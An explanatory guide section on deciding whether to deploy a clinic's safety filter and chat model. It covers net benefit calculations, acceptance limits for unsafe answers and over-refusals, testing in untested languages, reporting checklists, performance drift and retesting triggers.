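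## Deciding on deployment, reporting and monitoring

Even a well-calibrated guard classifier can do more harm than good if it blocks too many worried patients for each harmful request it catches. Before switching it on, the clinic has to weigh wrongly blocked patients against missed harmful requests. The usual way to do this in medicine is to calculate the net benefit.

### Net benefit

The formula is

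net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt).

For a filter, a true positive is a harmful request that it blocks, a false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and n is the number of requests. The threshold probability, pt, is the lowest probability of harm at which blocking is worthwhile. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at that threshold are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so he in effect considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and four false positives cancel out one true positive.

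Here are two invented sites with 1,000 requests each and a threshold of 0.2:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful requests caught | 80 | 12 |
| False alarms | 150 | 160 |
| Net benefit of the filter | 0.080 − 0.150 × 0.25 = 0.0425 | 0.012 − 0.160 × 0.25 = −0.028 |
| Net benefit of blocking everything | 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125 | 0.020 − 0.980 × 0.25 = −0.225 |
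| Net benefit of blocking nothing | 0 | 0 |

At site A, the filter is worth as much as catching 42.5 harmful requests per 1,000 with no false alarms. At site B, it does more harm than good, mainly because harmful requests are rarer there. Even if the filter were as accurate at site B as at site A, its net benefit there would be about −0.025.

Safety test sets usually contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does, which makes a filter look too useful. With site A's accuracy and a test set that is half harmful, the net benefit would be 0.38. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* warns of a similar problem in medical studies that deliberately include extra cases. The clinic should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity on the test set, then use the share of harmful requests in its own traffic (the prevalence):

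net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × pt / (1 − pt)

Sometimes the alternative to a filter is checking every message. If nurses at site A read every message before the model answers, then for every 1,000 messages the filter would save them from reading 750 harmless ones but miss 20 harmful ones. Each miss counts as four unnecessary checks, so the filter's net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 750 − (20 × 4) = 670 unnecessary checks. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend this calculation whenever the usual practice is to intervene for everyone.

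Vickers and colleagues also argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its advantage isn't statistically significant, just as someone in a hurry would take the bus route that has been faster on average. Confidence intervals are still useful for deciding whether to collect more data. The 95% intervals here are roughly 0.024 to 0.061 at site A and −0.037 to −0.019 at site B, so more data would probably not change either decision.

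### Disputed values and rare catastrophes

The threshold is a value judgment. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce, which subtracts the losses from false positives from the profit from true positives, and points out that in most applications nobody can measure either. Riley and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold before the analysis, after talking to clinical experts and groups of patients, and using a range if one value won't suit everyone. A decision curve plots the net benefit across that range. These are some points on the curves for the two sites, if the filter's cut-off stays fixed:

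| Threshold | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Site A, filter | Site A, block everything | Site B, filter | Site B, block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.004 | −0.032 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.063 | 0.000 | −0.006 | −0.089 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.043 | −0.125 | −0.028 | −0.225 |

At site A, the filter is the best of the three options at every threshold from about 3% to 35%, so people who weigh misses and false alarms very differently could still agree to use it. At site B, it is worth using only if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The clinic would first have to agree on whether a miss is that bad, or find a better filter.

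A single exchange rate also gives every harmful request the same weight. Suppose 80 of site A's harmful requests are insults and 20 ask for help with an overdose. If the filter catches 75 of the insults but only 5 of the overdose requests, its net benefit is still 0.0425. Net benefit would also stay the same if most of the 150 false alarms affected speakers of one dialect. The clinic should therefore calculate net benefit separately for serious harms and for each main group of users, with a threshold suited to each kind of harm.

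Many services can also do something between blocking and answering, such as adding a warning or asking a nurse to reply. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the net benefit measure to a continuum of decisions.

Net benefit is least useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose one request in a million seeks serious help with a biological weapon, and a filter that catches all such requests also blocks one harmless request in 1,000. At a threshold of 0.2, the filter's net benefit is negative. It becomes positive if a miss is weighted as more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is surely that bad, but nobody knows exactly how much worse it is or the true rate of such requests. These harms therefore need a separate rule based on worst-case testing.

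### Setting acceptance limits

Researchers often declare a prediction model validated because its c-statistic exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. Van Calster and colleagues object that such pass marks have no scientific basis. A comparison of two models for ovarian tumors shows how badly they can mislead. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025), in *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models to estimate the risk*, reviewed 11 studies of 8,271 tumors and pooled the results for patients who had surgery:

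| | ADNEX | RMI |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 61% |
| Specificity | 77% | 92% |
| Probability of being useful at a new center | 96% | 15% |

"Useful" means having a higher net benefit than either referring every patient to a cancer center or referring none. The researchers accepted up to ten referrals for each cancer found, a threshold of 10%. RMI would pass either c-statistic test, but it misses 39% of cancers. If 40 of 100 tumors were malignant, its net benefit would be 0.24, compared with 0.33 for referring everyone and 0.36 for ADNEX. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and three of the reviewers belong to the group that developed ADNEX, although independent colleagues assessed the studies linked to that group. Even with these limitations, the gap between 96% and 15% is large enough to matter.

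Limits for a language model should likewise come from the consequences of its errors at a particular site. A 5% unsafe-response rate means two or three harmful answers a month at a site with 50 harmful requests, and 250 at a site with 5,000. The clinic might write down these limits before testing in Swahili:

- The upper end of the 95% interval for the unsafe-response rate is at most 5%.
- The upper end of the interval for the over-refusal rate is at most 10%.
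- The guard classifier has a higher net benefit than blocking everything or nothing at every threshold from 5% to 20%.
- Testers who have already broken a reference model fail to get catastrophic help from this one in an agreed number of hours.

It should also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose people label the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts:

| Unsafe answers | 95% interval | Decision |
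|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.1% to 4.2% | Meets the limit |
| 45 | 3.4% to 6.0% | Unclear: test more prompts, or open only the booking service |
| 70 | 5.6% to 8.7% | Fails: fix the problem and test again with new prompts |

Without the middle row, a clinic eager to launch could treat 4.5% as a pass. It might also set a looser limit for Swahili because models do worse in that language. That would mean accepting more harm to Swahili speakers, so the clinic would need to state a reason, such as the lack of any other medical advice nearby.

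### Languages that nobody has tested

Patients will write in untested languages even if the clinic doesn't support them, and the model will usually answer. In the invented example of five tested languages, a sixth had about an even chance of exceeding the 5% limit, so the clinic shouldn't assume that the model will perform at its average level in an untested language. Riley and colleagues point out, though, that a model is more likely to work in a new setting if it has already done well in many different ones. A supplier could use the same kind of calculation as Barreñada and colleagues and require, for example, a 90% probability that a new language meets the limit before starting a pilot in it.

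Until someone has tested the system in a given language, the safest default is to detect messages in that language and pass them to a person. The clinic can then collect evidence in "silent mode", in which the system produces outputs that staff record and check but don't use. This works well for a guard classifier, which can score messages without blocking any, but less well for a chat model, because patients never see its answers and so never send the follow-ups those answers would have prompted. After the silent phase, a nurse could approve each answer before the patient receives it, which would let conversations continue.

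### What a report should contain

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report, including the setting, the outcome assessors' qualifications and any differences from the development data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) explains TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for studies with several hospitals or datasets, which should report results for each one as well as overall. Neither checklist mentions language, and only one of the 200 people who answered the second survey used to develop TRIPOD+AI was from Africa.

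In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) add items on the languages in the data, the model's version, the prompts and, for closed models, the date of the test. They also ask for the characteristics of any model that labels data. But *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes that TRIPOD-LLM has no dedicated item for automated judges or for the software that runs an agent, so a safety report has to add items for both.

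Adapted to language models, the combined list might look like this:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Sites | Each language, user group and deployment tested, and any that the service accepts but nobody tested |
| Origin of the prompts | Whether they are translated, adapted, native or real; who checked them; how many they removed |
| Definition of harm | The guideline, the raters' backgrounds and qualifications, and how often they agreed |
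| Judge accuracy | The judge's version and instructions, with its sensitivity, specificity and number of human labels in each language |
| Model version | The exact version, test dates, settings, operator's instructions, tools and filter cut-off |
| Results by site | Counts and intervals for harmful, refused and unclear answers, and for refusals of harmless requests |
| Heterogeneity | The variance between sites, the prediction interval for a new one, and how each site's requests differ from the English ones |
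| Updates | Every recalibration or round of training, with results before and after |
| Decision | The limits, who set them and when, and whether each site met them |

Current practice is far from this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. In medicine, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight chatbot studies and found that none had published its prompts in full.

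A complete report can still describe a poor study. Collins and colleagues stress that their checklist measures transparency and doesn't assess quality.

### How good results go out of date

Between 2001 and 2011, the mortality predicted by EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, rose while observed mortality fell. The number of deaths it wrongly predicted grew from 15 to 48 per 1,000 operations. Van Calster and colleagues report that patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may also have accepted riskier patients because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would not have noticed the growing error.

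More complex models drift too. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney injury models built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and followed until 2012. Regression models, random forests and neural networks all increasingly overestimated the risk, although their c-statistics stayed around 0.75.

Replacing an old model doesn't end the problem. According to *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, many studies have found that EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE, performs poorly in groups that differ in age, ethnicity or type of operation. Medical researchers have responded by regularly checking and updating their models. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) assessed EuroSCORE II in the Netherlands for every three-month period from 2013 to 2019. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the developers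 of QRISK, a British model of heart disease, update it every year.

A chat model's performance can change more suddenly, because a supplier can replace the model overnight. Users also change as new groups join and jailbreaks spread. The clinic needs two kinds of monitoring to tell these causes apart. To detect changes in the model, it can test the model each month with prompts drawn from a private pool, which keeps the requests comparable. To detect changes in the users, it can label a random sample of real messages, including blocked ones. If the unsafe-response rate rises only in real traffic, the model probably hasn't changed.

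Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a clinic tests its model every month at the 5% significance level and the model never changes, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold makes them rarer. Suppose the clinic tests 400 harmful prompts a month and usually finds 12 unsafe answers (3%). If it investigates only when it finds 23 or more, false alarms will occur in well under 1% of months. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the clinic has about a 60% chance of noticing in the first month and 85% within two.

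### Should local tests replace external validation?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further than adding monitoring. They propose "recurring local validation", which means testing a model at each site before deployment and regularly afterwards. They argue that passing a test on whatever data were available is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital. Its usefulness also depends on what local staff do with its predictions, which an outside dataset can't show.

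They add that many models rely on details of how a hospital works, so nobody should expect the same performance everywhere. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Epic's decision to adapt its sepsis model to each hospital fits their argument.

*All models are local* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, recommends a pilot phase for hospitals that have no data yet. It argues against relying on results from a similar population because there are no validated measures of similarity, and two hospitals with similar patients may work very differently. It also suggests that external validation may not be necessary, a claim missing from the later version.

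The argument for local testing is convincing, but clinics also need results from other sites. A clinic can't test every model on the market locally, so it needs outside results to choose which ones to test. Local tests are also small, so they can miss rare failures that a supplier would detect by pooling tests from many sites. Only results from several sites show how much performance varies between sites. Outside testers also have less reason to want a particular service to pass.

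Adapting a model to local data can make its predictions worse, so an adapted model needs a new test. Youssef and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on data from the silent phase, but in the lung transplant study, repeatedly re-estimating a model on small samples made its predictions far too extreme.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since a local test of an unchanged model is itself an external validation. Riley and colleagues call external validation a "necessary and continual" part of evaluation, which is compatible with recurring local tests. For language models, it makes sense for suppliers to publish results from many sites and for each site to make its own decision using a local test, repeated when something changes.

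### When to test again

The clinic should agree on the triggers before launch, because a busy team will otherwise tend to postpone the work:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a compressed or further-trained one | The full test in every language, including harmless requests and the judge's accuracy |
| New instructions or filter cut-off | Unsafe-response and over-refusal rates in every language |
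| New tools or access to records | Tests of actions, with the tools switched on, in every language |
| New users, such as teenagers | A new sample of their requests, ratings that take their circumstances into account, and the net benefit |
| New language | The full test, after a silent phase |
| New law, medical guideline or definition of harm | New labels for a sample of old answers, then new limits if necessary |
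| New judge | The judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language |
| Serious incident or new jailbreak | Worst-case tests straight away, then a check of recent traffic |
| Three months without any of these | A fresh sample of real messages and a check of the filter's calibration |

These triggers work only if the clinic knows that something has changed. Its contract should keep the model version fixed and require the supplier to give enough notice before replacing it for the clinic to run the full test. If the supplier won't agree, the monthly prompts may be the clinic's only warning.
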